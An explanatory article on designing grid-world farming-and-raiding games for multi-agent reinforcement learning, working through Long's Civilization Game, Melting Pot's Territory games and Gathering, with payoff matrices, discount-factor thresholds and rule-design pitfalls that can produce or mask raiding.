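# Grid-world games of farming and raiding: how to design them and what they show about cooperation among learning agents

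## The idea of a farming-and-raiding game

A farming-and-raiding game is a computer simulation in which several agents share a small board of squares, earn points from the squares they hold, and can invade other agents' squares. Researchers use such games to study when self-interested learners stop attacking one another, and whether they stop because of a norm, a ruler or the fear of retaliation.

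In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) built the Civilization Game as a model of life without government. On a 4 by 4 board with two agents, an agent that holds eight squares and stands at the edge of its land can farm or raid. It farms by stepping onto another of its own squares, which earns it one point for each square it holds, or 8 in all. It raids by stepping onto one of its neighbour's squares, which earns it the same 8 points plus a bonus of 10 and lets it take the square. The neighbour then loses 25 points on its own next turn. Compared with farming, the raid leaves the raider 10 points better off, the neighbour 25 worse off, and the two together 15 worse off.

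The rules allow an agent to raid its neighbour. The agent can't know in advance whether the neighbour will raid back, so it has to find out by playing.

### Learning by trial and error

A board like this is a grid world, a set of squares on which agents move and act step by step. Grid worlds are small enough to inspect by eye, which makes them popular in teaching. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to work through Q-learning, the method Long's agents use.

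The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve through reward. The state is a full description of the game at one moment. In the Civilization Game, it consists of where each agent stands, who holds which square, who has been raided since their last turn, and whose turn it is. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. The reward is the number of points an agent receives after an action. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe learning as a loop in which the agent observes the state and acts, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the agent revises its policy.

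The agent's aim is a large total over time rather than a large next reward. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 an agent counts only the next reward, while at γ near 1 it counts distant rewards almost in full. This matters for raiding because loot comes at once and reprisals come later. Suppose a raid brings 10 points now and a certain loss of 25 points k steps later. The raid is not worthwhile to the agent if 25γᵏ is greater than 10. With γ = 0.9, this happens only when the reprisal comes within 8 steps. With γ = 0.99, which is Long's setting, it happens when the reprisal comes within 91 steps.

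Q-learning turns the aim into a procedure. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry is a running estimate of the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each move the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the new estimate of the move's value minus the old entry. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old entry.

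Suppose every entry starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and the agent makes the raid described above for 18 points. The entry for raiding rises from 0 to 9, halfway to 18. Now suppose the neighbour starts to retaliate, so that the best entry in the state after a raid falls to −20. The next raid still earns 18 points, but the new estimate is 18 − 0.99 × 20 = −1.8, and the entry for raiding falls from 9 to 3.6. Retaliation deters this kind of agent only by lowering that entry.

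An agent that always chose the highest entry would never discover what the other actions bring. The usual remedy is to act at random with a small probability, epsilon, and to take the best-looking action the rest of the time. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, started epsilon at 1.0 and lowered it to 0.1 as training went on. It can also stay high throughout. In the main grid-world runs of *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), a lone agent moved wholly at random while it learned, and the researchers tested its policy separately with the randomness switched off. (Readers of Long's thesis should know that its text defines epsilon the other way round, as the chance of taking the best action. This looks like a slip, since Long shrinks epsilon over time, which on that definition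 would make the agents more and more erratic.)

All of this works best when the same action in the same state brings the same rewards, on average, over time. Other learners break this condition because their behaviour changes. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where Paper is the right answer to an opponent that always plays Rock, but the right answer changes as the opponent learns, even though the rules stay the same. On the raiding board, a neighbour that still moves mostly at random will seldom hit back on purpose, so the agent's entry for raiding rises. Once the neighbour learns to retaliate, that entry is out of date, and by the time the agent has corrected it, the neighbour may have changed again, partly in response.

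This instability remains even when agents take turns. Agents in the Civilization Game move one at a time, which makes the immediate result of each move certain, but the others still act between an agent's turns. Long points out that Q-learning normally settles on an optimal policy in a fixed world with finitely many states, but that no general theory covers its performance once other actors can interfere. Leibo and colleagues accept the instability as part of what they want to model. Each of their agents treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about how the other learns, which they call a kind of bounded rationality.

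### Greed and fear

Before anyone can say that raiding is a dilemma, and not simply a bad habit or a sensible way to earn points, the payoffs need a closer look. Game theorists start with two players who each make one choice, to cooperate or to defect; in this setting, to farm or to raid. Four payoffs describe the game. R, the reward, goes to each player when both farm. P, the punishment, goes to each when both raid. If one raids and the other farms, the raider gets T, the temptation, and the farmer gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

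1. R > P: both do better under peace than under mutual raiding.
2. R > S: peace is better than farming while the other raids.
3. 2R > T + S: the pair cannot do better by taking turns at raiding and being the victim.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives players a reason to raid. T − R, the gain from raiding a peaceful neighbour, is called greed. P − S, the loss a player avoids by raiding when the neighbour raids too, is called fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a 2016 paper on cooperation among organisations, stresses that both words refer to differences between payoffs. They imply nothing about emotions, so a game can involve fear in this sense even if its players cannot be afraid.

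Two of the classic dilemmas matter most for raiding games. The payoffs below come from Leibo and colleagues, with cooperation renamed farming and defection renamed raiding. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Farm | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| **Farm** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Raid** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Farm | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| **Farm** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Raid** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

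In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, and greed and fear are both 1. Raiding gives a higher payoff than farming, both against a farmer (4 rather than 3) and against a raider (1 rather than 0), so a self-interested player raids whatever it expects the other to do. Two such players get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by farming.

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a deer together or desert the hunt to chase a hare. R and T change places in the order, as *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (2024) sets out: R > T > P > S. Fear is still 1, but greed is −1, so nobody gains by raiding a neighbour who is certain to farm. Mutual farming and mutual raiding are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. What a player should do depends on its expectations. If the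 neighbour farms with probability p, farming is worth 4p and raiding is worth 3p + (1 − p), and farming wins once p passes one half. (The third classic dilemma, Chicken, has greed without fear.)

The difference affects what could end the raiding. In a Stag Hunt, it is enough to convince each agent that the others will probably farm, because farming is then in its own interest. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) confirms earlier findings that optimistic learners coordinate better in this game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the same assurance doesn't help, because a neighbour who is sure to farm is still worth raiding. Either something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty from a ruler, or the players have to meet again, so that a raid can bring a later reprisal.

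### Why single moves are not enough

On a real board, an agent chooses between farming and raiding repeatedly, in different situations. A step onto a neighbour's square might be an unprovoked raid, a reprisal, an attempt to recover land that the neighbour took two turns ago, or a random move made with probability epsilon. The step looks the same and earns the same bonus in each case, so an observer has to look at an agent's policy, meaning what it does across many situations, to tell whether it is peaceful or predatory.

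Leibo and colleagues used this idea to define a sequential social dilemma. Their definition starts with a Markov game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. A Markov game is a game of many steps in which the current state and everyone's actions together determine the rewards and the odds of each next state. The researcher takes a policy from each set, plays every pairing from the same starting state, and calculates each player's expected discounted total reward. These totals form a payoff matrix in which two cooperative policies yield R, two defecting policies yield P, and the mixed pairing yields S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the four totals satisfy the conditions above for at least one starting state.

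Sorting policies into cooperative and defecting takes some judgement. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so the researcher has to pick a measure of behaviour and two cut-offs. Long counted invasions and called a policy cooperative if it made fewer than 5 per hundred moves and defecting if it made more than 15. Policies in between belong to neither set. Two researchers with different cut-offs could in principle find different dilemmas in the same game.

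The best evidence that the added complexity of a grid world is useful comes from the two games in the 2017 paper. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey, and each can earn more if both are close by at the capture. Either game can reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix. Yet when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, which no two-by-two matrix could have predicted. Their explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and greater capacity favours whichever behaviour is harder.

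This effect probably matters less in the Civilization Game, where a raid is an ordinary step in one of four directions and needs no aim. There the sequence matters mainly because land changes hands and a victim responds turns after the raid. Long's usual board also holds four agents, so a scheme made for two fits it less well. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) check the games in *SocialJax*, a newer suite of sequential social dilemmas, with Schelling diagrams, which plot the payoffs of cooperating and defecting against the number of other players who cooperate.

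### From Hobbes to the grid

The English philosopher Hobbes described this scenario in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined a condition, which later writers call the state of nature, where no common power keeps people in check. Those who "plant, sow, build, or possess a convenient seat" must expect others to come and take it from them, and the invader then faces the same danger from someone else, so people have little reason to cultivate anything.

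Hobbes wrote that people invade for gain, for safety and for reputation. Gain corresponds fairly well to greed in the payoff sense, and safety to fear. Reputation has no counterpart in the Civilization Game, which awards no points for esteem. Hobbes also came close to the point about policies when he defined war as a known disposition to fight rather than the fighting itself. He compared it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

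Long, who wrote the thesis for the departments of computer science and government, took the subject from Hobbes and the format from Leibo and colleagues. The game differs from Hobbes's account in some ways. His invaders arrive "with forces united" and may take a victim's life or liberty, whereas Long's agents raid alone and their victims keep playing with fewer points. The game follows Hobbes more closely on ownership. He held that without government there is no "mine and thine", and people have only what they can get, for as long as they can keep it. On Long's board, a square belongs to whoever stepped on it last.

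Scholars disagree about which matrix fits Hobbes's picture. Long cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who prefers the Stag Hunt as a model of the social contract. Hobbes's text gives some support to that reading. He thought people should lay down their right to everything if others will do so too, but that anyone who did it alone would make himself prey, which corresponds to fear (P > S). But he also wrote of people who invade for gain, and of some who enjoy conquest beyond what their safety requires, which sounds more like greed. The text alone does not settle which matrix fits, and one reason to build the game is that we can measure its payoffs.

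### Raiding and overuse

Raiding is a different problem from overusing a common stock, though both can pit the individual against the group. A boat that takes too many fish from a shared lake harms everyone who fishes there, including its own crew, but the harm to each is usually small and delayed. A raid soon harms one particular holder, who has an obvious culprit to retaliate against. Retaliation can hardly play the same role when the damage is spread across many victims. The rules that might restrain the agents differ too. "Keep off your neighbour's land" requires only that everyone can see who holds what, whereas "take no more than your share" requires some way of deciding what each share is.

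Gathering fits neither description. Its apples belong to nobody until someone picks them, and each grows back after a fixed delay, so the players cannot exhaust the supply. They fight to clear a rival out of the way. Two of its results may therefore not apply to raiding. Leibo and colleagues found that aggression faded when apples were plentiful, because a single player could not collect them all, but in the Civilization Game the raid bonus is 10 points however rich the land is. They also found that more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, were more aggressive. Firing the beam earns nothing immediately, but it lets the player collect more apples later while the rival is absent. A raider of held land gets the loot first and faces reprisals afterwards, so patience should discourage raiding if victims hit back.

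## Laying out the land, the moves and the raid

The designer of a raiding game decides how agents acquire land, what a raid takes from its victim, whether agents move in turn or all at once, what they can see, and whether and how a victim can respond. These decisions make some questions easier to study than others. They can also cause or prevent raids without any agent having learned to raid or to hold back, and readers may mistake the result for learned behavior.

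### The rules of the Civilization Game

On Long's usual board of 4 by 4 squares, up to four agents start in the corners. When all four corners are filled, the starting positions are equivalent, each with two neighbouring squares and a rival three steps away along each edge. A square belongs to whoever stepped on it last, so an agent keeps its land when it moves on. Long describes every square as containing either an agent or some agent's land, so there are no free squares and an agent can gain land only by raiding. If the board starts with free squares instead, there is an opening rush in which agents can expand without hurting anyone.

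On its turn an agent moves one square up, down, left or right. It may not leave the board or enter a square where another agent stands. The program then updates the game in a fixed order:

1. It puts the agent on the new square.
2. If that square belonged to someone else, it sets the owner's "invaded" flag to true.
3. It labels the square the agent has just left as the agent's land.
4. If the agent's own flag was true, it resets the flag to false.
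5. It passes the turn to the next agent.

If the agent's flag was true when its turn began, the program deducts the raid penalty from its reward for that turn. (The formula printed for step 5 divides by the number of agents minus one and takes the remainder. With four agents, the fourth would never move, and with two, the first would move every time. Long presumably meant to divide by the number of agents.)

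The flag records only whether a raid happened. If three agents raid the same neighbour between two of its turns, each collects a bonus of 10, but the victim receives only one penalty of 25. The group therefore gains 5 points in that round instead of suffering a social loss. Replacing the flag with a counter would fix this.

An agent collects income from its land on every turn, wherever it steps, so farming is not a separate move. "Farming" is just the name for a turn on which the agent stepped onto its own land. A raider therefore gives up no income, whereas a player that fires its beam in Gathering, the apple-picking game, uses a step in which it could have walked towards an apple. Long's rule has the advantage that the immediate gain from a raid is exactly the bonus, but it makes peace hard to recognise. An agent that has learned to stay at home looks the same, and earns the same income,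 as one that wanders aimlessly in the middle of a large holding.

### Raids that no agent chose

An agent may stand still only when it has no other legal move. Entering a neighbour's land counts as a legal move, so an agent surrounded by other agents' land has to raid.

Suppose agent A has just moved into the top left corner from the square to its right, which it owns. Agent C owns the square below. Agent B now raids the square A just left and stands on it. The edge of the board blocks two directions and B blocks a third, so A's only legal move is down, onto C's land. A may not stay where it is if it has a legal move, so it must raid C. A gets a raid bonus and C gets a penalty, although C has done nothing.

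An agent that has just moved leaves behind a square it owns, and it can step back there unless another agent enters the square before its next turn. Forced raids therefore almost always follow another raid, and a single random step across a border can set off a short chain of them. Forced raids also count towards invasions per hundred moves, Long's measure of how cooperative a policy is.

The size of the board affects this measure too. On a 4 by 4 board split down the middle between two agents, an agent that moves at random, and is equally likely to be on any of its eight squares, would cross the border on about 15 moves in a hundred. That is roughly the level above which Long calls a policy defecting. On a 12 by 12 board split the same way, it would cross on about 4 moves in a hundred and count as cooperative by Long's cut-off, although it has learned nothing in either case. Both rates would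 rise as play went on, because random raids soon turn the land into a patchwork with longer borders. Anyone who changes the size of the board should first measure how often a random player raids on the new board.

Letting agents stand still whenever they like would prevent forced raids. Gathering allows this, and so does *TerraLingua* (2026), a grid world for agents built on language models. But in a game where land yields income every turn, an agent could then collect it without ever moving, and a learner that had merely got stuck on "stay" would look peaceful. It may be better to keep Long's rule and count forced raids separately, which is easy because the program already computes the legal moves.

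### Claims that take time to pay

Land in the Civilization Game yields a return from the holder's next turn, while in the Territory games the holder has to wait longer. The Territory games are part of Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games from DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) revised it.

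The land here consists of walls, which players cannot walk through. A player claims a wall by touching it or by firing a claiming beam. The beam reaches two squares, so it can also claim a second wall behind the first. In the 2022 version, the player touches walls with a paintbrush or flings paint at them, with the same effect. A claimed wall takes the player's colour but gives no reward until it becomes active, after 100 steps under the 2021 rules or 25 under the 2022 rules. It then rewards its owner at random, at a rate of 0.01 per step. Each reward is 1 point, according to the documentation of meltingpot-pz's *Territory*, a version of the game for another software library.

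These numbers fix what a wall is worth. If a player claims it at step t of a 1,000-step episode and the delay is d steps, the expected total is

0.01 × (1000 − t − d)

If nobody interferes, a wall claimed at the start earns 9 points on average under the 2021 rules and 9.75 under the 2022 rules. Luck makes the score vary, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

The change from 100 to 25 steps is large for a learner that discounts the future, though it looks minor in these totals. The Melting Pot researchers trained their agents with a discount factor γ of 0.99 in both versions. A wall that yields a reward of 0.01 per step for a long time, starting d steps from now, is worth about 0.01 × γᵈ / (1 − γ), which equals γᵈ when γ = 0.99.

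| | 2021 rules | 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a claim pays | 100 steps | 25 steps |
| Expected total from a wall claimed at the start | 9 | 9.75 |
| Discounted value at the moment of claiming | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Expected income lost when an active wall changes hands | 1 | 0.25 |

The shorter delay roughly doubles the value of a fresh claim to the learner. It also makes theft less wasteful. When a player paints over a neighbour's active wall, nobody earns anything from it until the new claim becomes active, so a shorter delay reduces the two players' combined loss. If agents painted over each other's walls more often under the 2022 rules, this change in the payoffs could explain it without any difference in their ability to cooperate.

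A delay before a painted wall becomes active is useful for studying possession, because players then benefit from land only if their neighbours leave it alone for a while. Two players who keep repainting the same wall before it becomes active earn nothing from it.

The map affects how hard it is for players to reach peace. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms whose walls they can claim, and they have to break through a wall to invade. An agent that only paints what is near it already respects the borders. In Territory: Open, nine players start close together, away from the walls, and some parts of the map are richer than others. Territory: Inside Out, added in the 2022 version, puts five players in a maze that changes each episode, so they have to keep working out new borders. Peace in the maze is better evidence of learned restraint than peace in the rooms, where the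 designer has already drawn the borders.

### What a raid takes

A raid can take loot, land or the victim's place in the game. In *TerraLingua*, it takes only loot. An agent takes a chosen amount of energy from a nearby agent, and the map doesn't change. This is the easiest kind of raid to analyse because its direct effect ends immediately. Long's raid also takes a square, which keeps yielding resources to the raider until someone takes it back. This moves the border and changes which squares the agents can reach next, so the raid's effects are harder to separate from those of later raids.

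A more drastic option is to remove the victim. In Gathering, a player hit twice by the beam is out of the game for a set number of steps. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues varied that number and found that longer absences led to more aggressive policies.

In the Territory games, players carry a second beam, the zapping beam. Under the 2022 rules, two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all the walls that player had claimed become unclaimed again. Two hits also destroy a wall permanently, leaving a gap that anyone can walk through.

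The value of removing a rival therefore depends on who gets to its walls first. If a player removes a rival at step 200 and has claimed all ten of its walls by step 300, then under the 2021 rules the walls become active at step 400 and bring in 10 × 0.01 × 600 = 60 points by the end. Ten walls held from the start bring in 90. But any player can claim the rival's walls. In a nine-player game, if the eight survivors share them equally, the attacker gets only 7.5 points, the same as each of the seven who took no part in the fight. The attacker does best when it is alone with its victim, so the layout of the map can encourage or discourage this kind of attack regardless of what the agents have learned about each other.

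Agapiou and colleagues include test scenarios that show the same effect without an attack, by adding a bot that does nothing. The other players can split the bot's share of the land, which raises an equal share by a quarter on the five-player map and by an eighth on the nine-player maps. They warn that even this gain may upset a peaceful group. In the Rooms map, a player that takes over the idle bot's room may hold more than it can defend, which may tempt the neighbours to invade.

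Permanent removal also limits retaliation. Long's victims stay on the board and can strike back for the rest of the game, but a player removed from a Territory game cannot. According to the documentation of meltingpot-pz, the first hit freezes its target, so the victim may be unable to shoot back before the second. This gives players a reason to shoot first for safety, which was one of Hobbes's three motives for invasion. These games are therefore useful for studying pre-emptive attack, but poorly suited to testing whether victims can teach a raider to stop.

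Measures of fighting can also mislead, because once most players are gone, few are left to fight and the later part of an episode will look calm. Leibo and colleagues avoided this in Gathering by dividing the number of beam shots by the time both players were in the game. A study of Territory needs a similar correction.

### Moving in turn or together

Raids are easy to follow because Long's agents move in turn. Each change on the board is the work of one agent, and a reprisal plainly comes after the raid that provoked it. But turn-taking also means that two agents can't surprise each other by invading at the same moment.

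In most comparable games, agents act simultaneously. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), for example, uses a 6 by 6 board on which six agents choose their actions in parallel. A designer who uses simultaneous moves has to decide what happens when two agents try to enter the same square, or when a raider steps onto a square just as its owner returns.

In *PettingZoo*, a paper that introduced a library of multi-agent games, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) point out that ordinary code carries out "simultaneous" moves one after another, in a hidden order. They found that this had caused an error, unnoticed for years, in an open-source version of Cleanup, a grid world in which agents clean a river so that apples will grow. The program settled contests over a square at random, but it always fired the agents' cleaning beams in the same order. As a result,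 two agents could clean either two river squares or one from the same positions and with the same actions, depending on which agent came first in the program's list.

A similar error in a raiding game could repeatedly hand contested land to the same agent. That agent would grow rich and might look like a successful conqueror, while the others looked timid. A simple check is to swap the agents' labels, replay the same moves and see whether anything changes. Terry and colleagues recommend writing the game so that agents explicitly take turns, each seeing the board as the previous move left it.

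Acting in sequence also makes it easier to see what caused a reward. Terry and colleagues studied a pursuit game in which the evaders moved at random after the pursuers had moved but before the program gave out rewards. When they removed the part of the reward that depended on those later moves, one learning algorithm earned about 22% more on average and another about 16% more. The Civilization Game has a related weakness, even though its players take turns. A victim receives the penalty for a raid on its next turn, combined with its income from land in a single number, so the loss coincides with a move that didn't cause it. Logging the penalty and the income separately would at least let the experimenter see this.

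The timing of players' updates can by itself decide whether cooperation survives. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran a well-known model in which players on a 99 by 99 grid play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and then copy the highest scorer nearby. They started with one defector in the middle of a grid of cooperators. Cooperators and defectors kept coexisting in shifting patterns when all players updated together, but when players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

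Those players only copied their neighbours and had no memory, so the result does not show that turn-taking makes Q-learners raid. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a later review, reports that one-at-a-time updating can help or hurt cooperation in Snowdrift games, which have the same order of payoffs as Chicken. Still, if a raiding game yields peace under one timing rule, it is worth running the game under the other before attributing the peace to the agents.

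### What the agents see

Every agent in the Civilization Game sees the full state, so hidden borders or unseen neighbours cannot explain any raiding that persists. The drawback is a very large number of possible states, about 67 million by Long's count for four agents on a 4 by 4 board.

Even this full view doesn't identify the raider, which matters for retaliation. The flag shows only that a raid has happened. With two agents the raider must be the other one, but with four the victim has to guess from the others' positions, because the raider's arrival has erased the old label of the square it took. Q-learners like Long's act on the current state alone, so they can't reliably retaliate against the right agent. They may hit bystanders instead, and an observer might mistake this lack of information for general hostility. Storing the raider's number instead of a yes or no would solve the problem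 but add still more states.

Melting Pot's players see a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead of them, one behind and five columns to either side. They can lose a wall without noticing, or take a hit from behind. Agents in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* see only one square in each direction, so an agent away from the edges sees 9 of the 36 squares. Limited sight is more realistic, and it lets researchers study scouting and surprise. It can also make agents seem peaceful when they have few chances to raid because they rarely see each other.

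### Defending and recovering land

A victim in the Civilization Game has almost no defence. Nobody can enter an occupied square, so an agent protects the square it is standing on, but it normally has to leave that square on its next turn. It also can't retake a lost square immediately, because each agent moves once per round and the raider is still standing there when the victim's turn comes. The victim can recover the land on its second turn after the raid at the earliest, and this counts as a raid too, with the usual bonus and penalty.

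Because defence is so weak, fear of reprisal is one of the few things that could restrain a self-interested raider, which makes the game well suited to studying retaliation. It is less suited to studying property, because the board keeps no record of who held a square before, so the same rules apply to an owner retaking a square and a thief seizing one. A designer who wants to know whether agents distinguish the two would have to add that record.

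When victims can neither defend themselves nor punish attackers, an absence of fighting may mean that they have given in. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a trading game with no action for punishing others. In one trial, two agents that were trading with each other gave up some of their greens to a third, which then left them alone, so the arrangement would look peaceful in a count of attacks. The paper compares this to tolerated theft, an explanation of food sharing in which the holder lets food go because defending it isn't worthwhile.

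A territory can also stay quiet because the agents are unequally armed. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes an experiment in which only one of twelve agents had a beam that could temporarily remove others from the game. That agent learned to keep the rest out of an area of its own, where it generally maintained a healthy stock. It earned more than they did while roaming over less of the map. The others stayed out because they had no weapon, so the result doesn't show that they had learned to respect a border.

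The Territory games remove that inequality by giving every player the same beam. But players can use the beam to attack as well as defend, and a player defending against an invader may eliminate it permanently. To tell an invasion from a defence, a researcher has to record who fired, whose walls were nearby and who had crossed into whose land.

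## Setting the gain from raiding and the loss from being raided

Once the rules of movement and ownership are in place, two numbers decide most of what a self-interested agent should do: the raider's bonus, b, and the victim's penalty, L. Long set them at 10 and 25. On its own turn, an agent in the Civilization Game receives

reward = (squares it holds) + 10 × (1 if it raids on this turn) − 25 × (1 if anyone has raided it since its last turn)

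and on other agents' turns it receives nothing.

### A single encounter

The incentives are easiest to see without the board. Suppose two agents each earn a farm income f, each decides once whether to raid the other, and no land changes hands. The four payoffs are then

R = f  T = f + b  S = f − L  P = f + b − L

With Long's numbers and a farm income of 8, they are:

| | Farm | Raid |
|---|---|---|
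| **Farm** | 8, 8 | −17, 18 |
| **Raid** | 18, −17 | −7, −7 |

These payoffs can be checked against the four conditions for a social dilemma. R − P is L − b, so mutual farming pays more than mutual raiding if L is greater than b. R − S is L, which is positive. 2R − (T + S) is also L − b, so under the same condition the pair can't do better by taking turns as raider and victim. Greed, T − R, and fear, P − S, both equal b. The one-shot game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever L exceeds b and b is above zero. If b exceeds L, mutual raiding pays both agents more than mutual farming and there is no dilemma.

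Farm income doesn't affect any of these comparisons, because an agent collects it whether or not it raids. Doubling it makes both agents richer but gives neither a reason to stop raiding.

The penalty also cancels out of greed and fear. Long made it larger than the bonus to reflect Hobbes's view that people dread invasion more than they enjoy its profits. But this doesn't increase fear in the payoff sense, because a victim loses 25 points whether or not it also raids. A larger penalty makes peace more valuable to the pair without changing either agent's incentive to raid in a single encounter.

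Anyone rebuilding the game should use the numbers in Long's reward formula, where the raider gains 10 points and the victim loses 25. The caption to the picture of the board swaps these numbers. With a farm income of 8, the caption's version would give each agent 23 points for mutual raiding and 8 for mutual farming, so constant raiding would be best for each agent and for the group. The caption is almost certainly a mistake, because the description of the experiments agrees with the formula.

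### What retaliation has to do

The victim loses the L points, so the penalty can't deter a raider unless others raid it in return. Against a neighbour that never retaliates, each raid gains the raider 10 points, whatever the discount factor or L. Raising L from 25 to 100 would leave that gain unchanged and increase the group's net loss per raid from 15 points to 90.

Suppose they do, and that one raid sets off mutual raiding for the rest of the game. Compared with an agent that keeps the peace, the raider gains b on every turn, starting now, and loses L on every turn except the first. With discount factor γ, the gains add up to b/(1 − γ) and the losses to γL/(1 − γ). Peace is at least as good as raiding when

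γ ≥ b/L

This is the standard threshold for repeated dilemmas, (T − R)/(T − P), with the raiding payoffs substituted. For Long's numbers it is 10/25, or 0.4. An agent should refrain from raiding if it values a point on its next turn at 0.4 points now or more. Long's agents have γ = 0.99, far above that threshold. Raising the bonus to 20 would raise the threshold to 0.8.

A single reprisal on the next turn gives the same threshold as permanent war, since the raider gains b and then loses γL. The threat is also credible, because the agent that retaliates collects a raid bonus.

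Long's agents could get stuck raiding each other forever, even though they can't remember a raid after the victim's next move. They act only on the current state, and the flag that marks a victim resets to false when the victim moves. But if both agents follow the rule "raid if the flag is true, otherwise farm", one raid sets the victim's flag to true, the victim's reprisal sets the raider's flag to true, and so on. A random step across the border can start this cycle as easily as a deliberate raid.

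Repetition also changes which dilemma the agents face. Take two policies, "farm until someone raids me, then raid for ever" and "always raid", and add up the discounted payoffs of each pairing. Fear is still b, but greed becomes

(b − γL) / (1 − γ)

The game is a Stag Hunt when γ is above b/L, because greed is then negative, and a Prisoner's Dilemma when γ is below b/L. This supports Long's view that the ratio of bonus to penalty decides between the two, although every result in the thesis uses a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 25. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 25, the bonus would have to be above 24.75 for the game to be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

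At Long's settings, greed is −1,475 and fear is 10, so an agent choosing between the two policies should farm if it thinks there is even a 0.7% chance that its neighbour is a farmer who retaliates. Despite this low threshold, mutual raiding is still an equilibrium, and ordinary Q-learners mostly fail to reach the peaceful one.

### What captured land adds

So far a raid has brought only loot, but the captured square also pays the raider one point a turn. A square held for h turns pays h points in all, and its value at the moment of the raid is

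γ + γ² + … + γʰ = γ(1 − γʰ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the square is worth more than the loot if the raider can expect to hold it for at least 11 turns. A square held forever is worth 99 points, nearly ten times the loot.

Captured land transfers income from the victim to the raider, so the group's loss from a raid stays at L − b. Its only effect is to make raiding more attractive, by an amount that depends on how soon the victim takes land back.

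If the victim retaliates immediately, the captured land hardly affects the threshold. Each reprisal also takes a square, so the two agents hold equal land again before the raider's next turn and the threshold stays at 0.4. Even if the raider stayed one square ahead throughout a permanent war, the threshold would rise only to b/(L − 1), or about 0.42, because the extra point per turn is small compared with a penalty of 25.

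A slow reprisal is another matter. Suppose the victim raids back once, just before the raider's k-th turn after the raid, and takes a square as it does so. The raider has had the extra income for k − 1 turns, and peace is at least as good as raiding when

b + γ(1 − γᵏ⁻¹) / (1 − γ) ≤ γᵏL

The table shows the latest turn, counting only the raider's own, on which a reprisal can come and still deter a raid when b = 10 and L = 25.

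| Discount factor | Loot only | Loot and one square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 turn | 1 turn |
| 0.9 | 8 turns | 5 turns |
| 0.99 | 91 turns | 13 turns |
| Close to 1 | any delay | 16 turns |

A patient agent gives more weight to a distant reprisal, but also to the income from holding land for a long time. If a raid brings only loot, a reprisal, however late, will deter an agent that hardly discounts the future. If the raid brings land as well, the same agent will raid whenever it expects to hold the square for more than 15 turns. If the land were richer and each square paid 2 points a turn, the limit for a very patient agent would fall from 16 turns to 8.

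(These figures apply the discount factor once per turn of the raider's own. Long's formula for long-term payoffs applies it at every step of the game, including the other agents' moves. With four agents, that comes to about 0.96 per round. A square held for ever is then worth about 24 points, and a reprisal has to come within 9 rounds to deter a raid.)

A small change to the rules would turn patience against peace altogether. Suppose a reprisal on the raider's next turn costs it 25 points but returns no land. The raider then keeps the square for good, and peace requires

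25γ ≥ 10 + γ / (1 − γ)

The reprisal deters raiding only when the discount factor is between about 0.43 and 0.93. Less patient agents raid because they give too little weight to the reprisal, and more patient agents raid because the land is worth more to them than what they lose in the reprisal. At γ = 0.99, the raider gains 109 points from the raid and loses less than 25 in the reprisal. A designer who adds a fine for raiding should therefore check whether the raider also has to give the square back.

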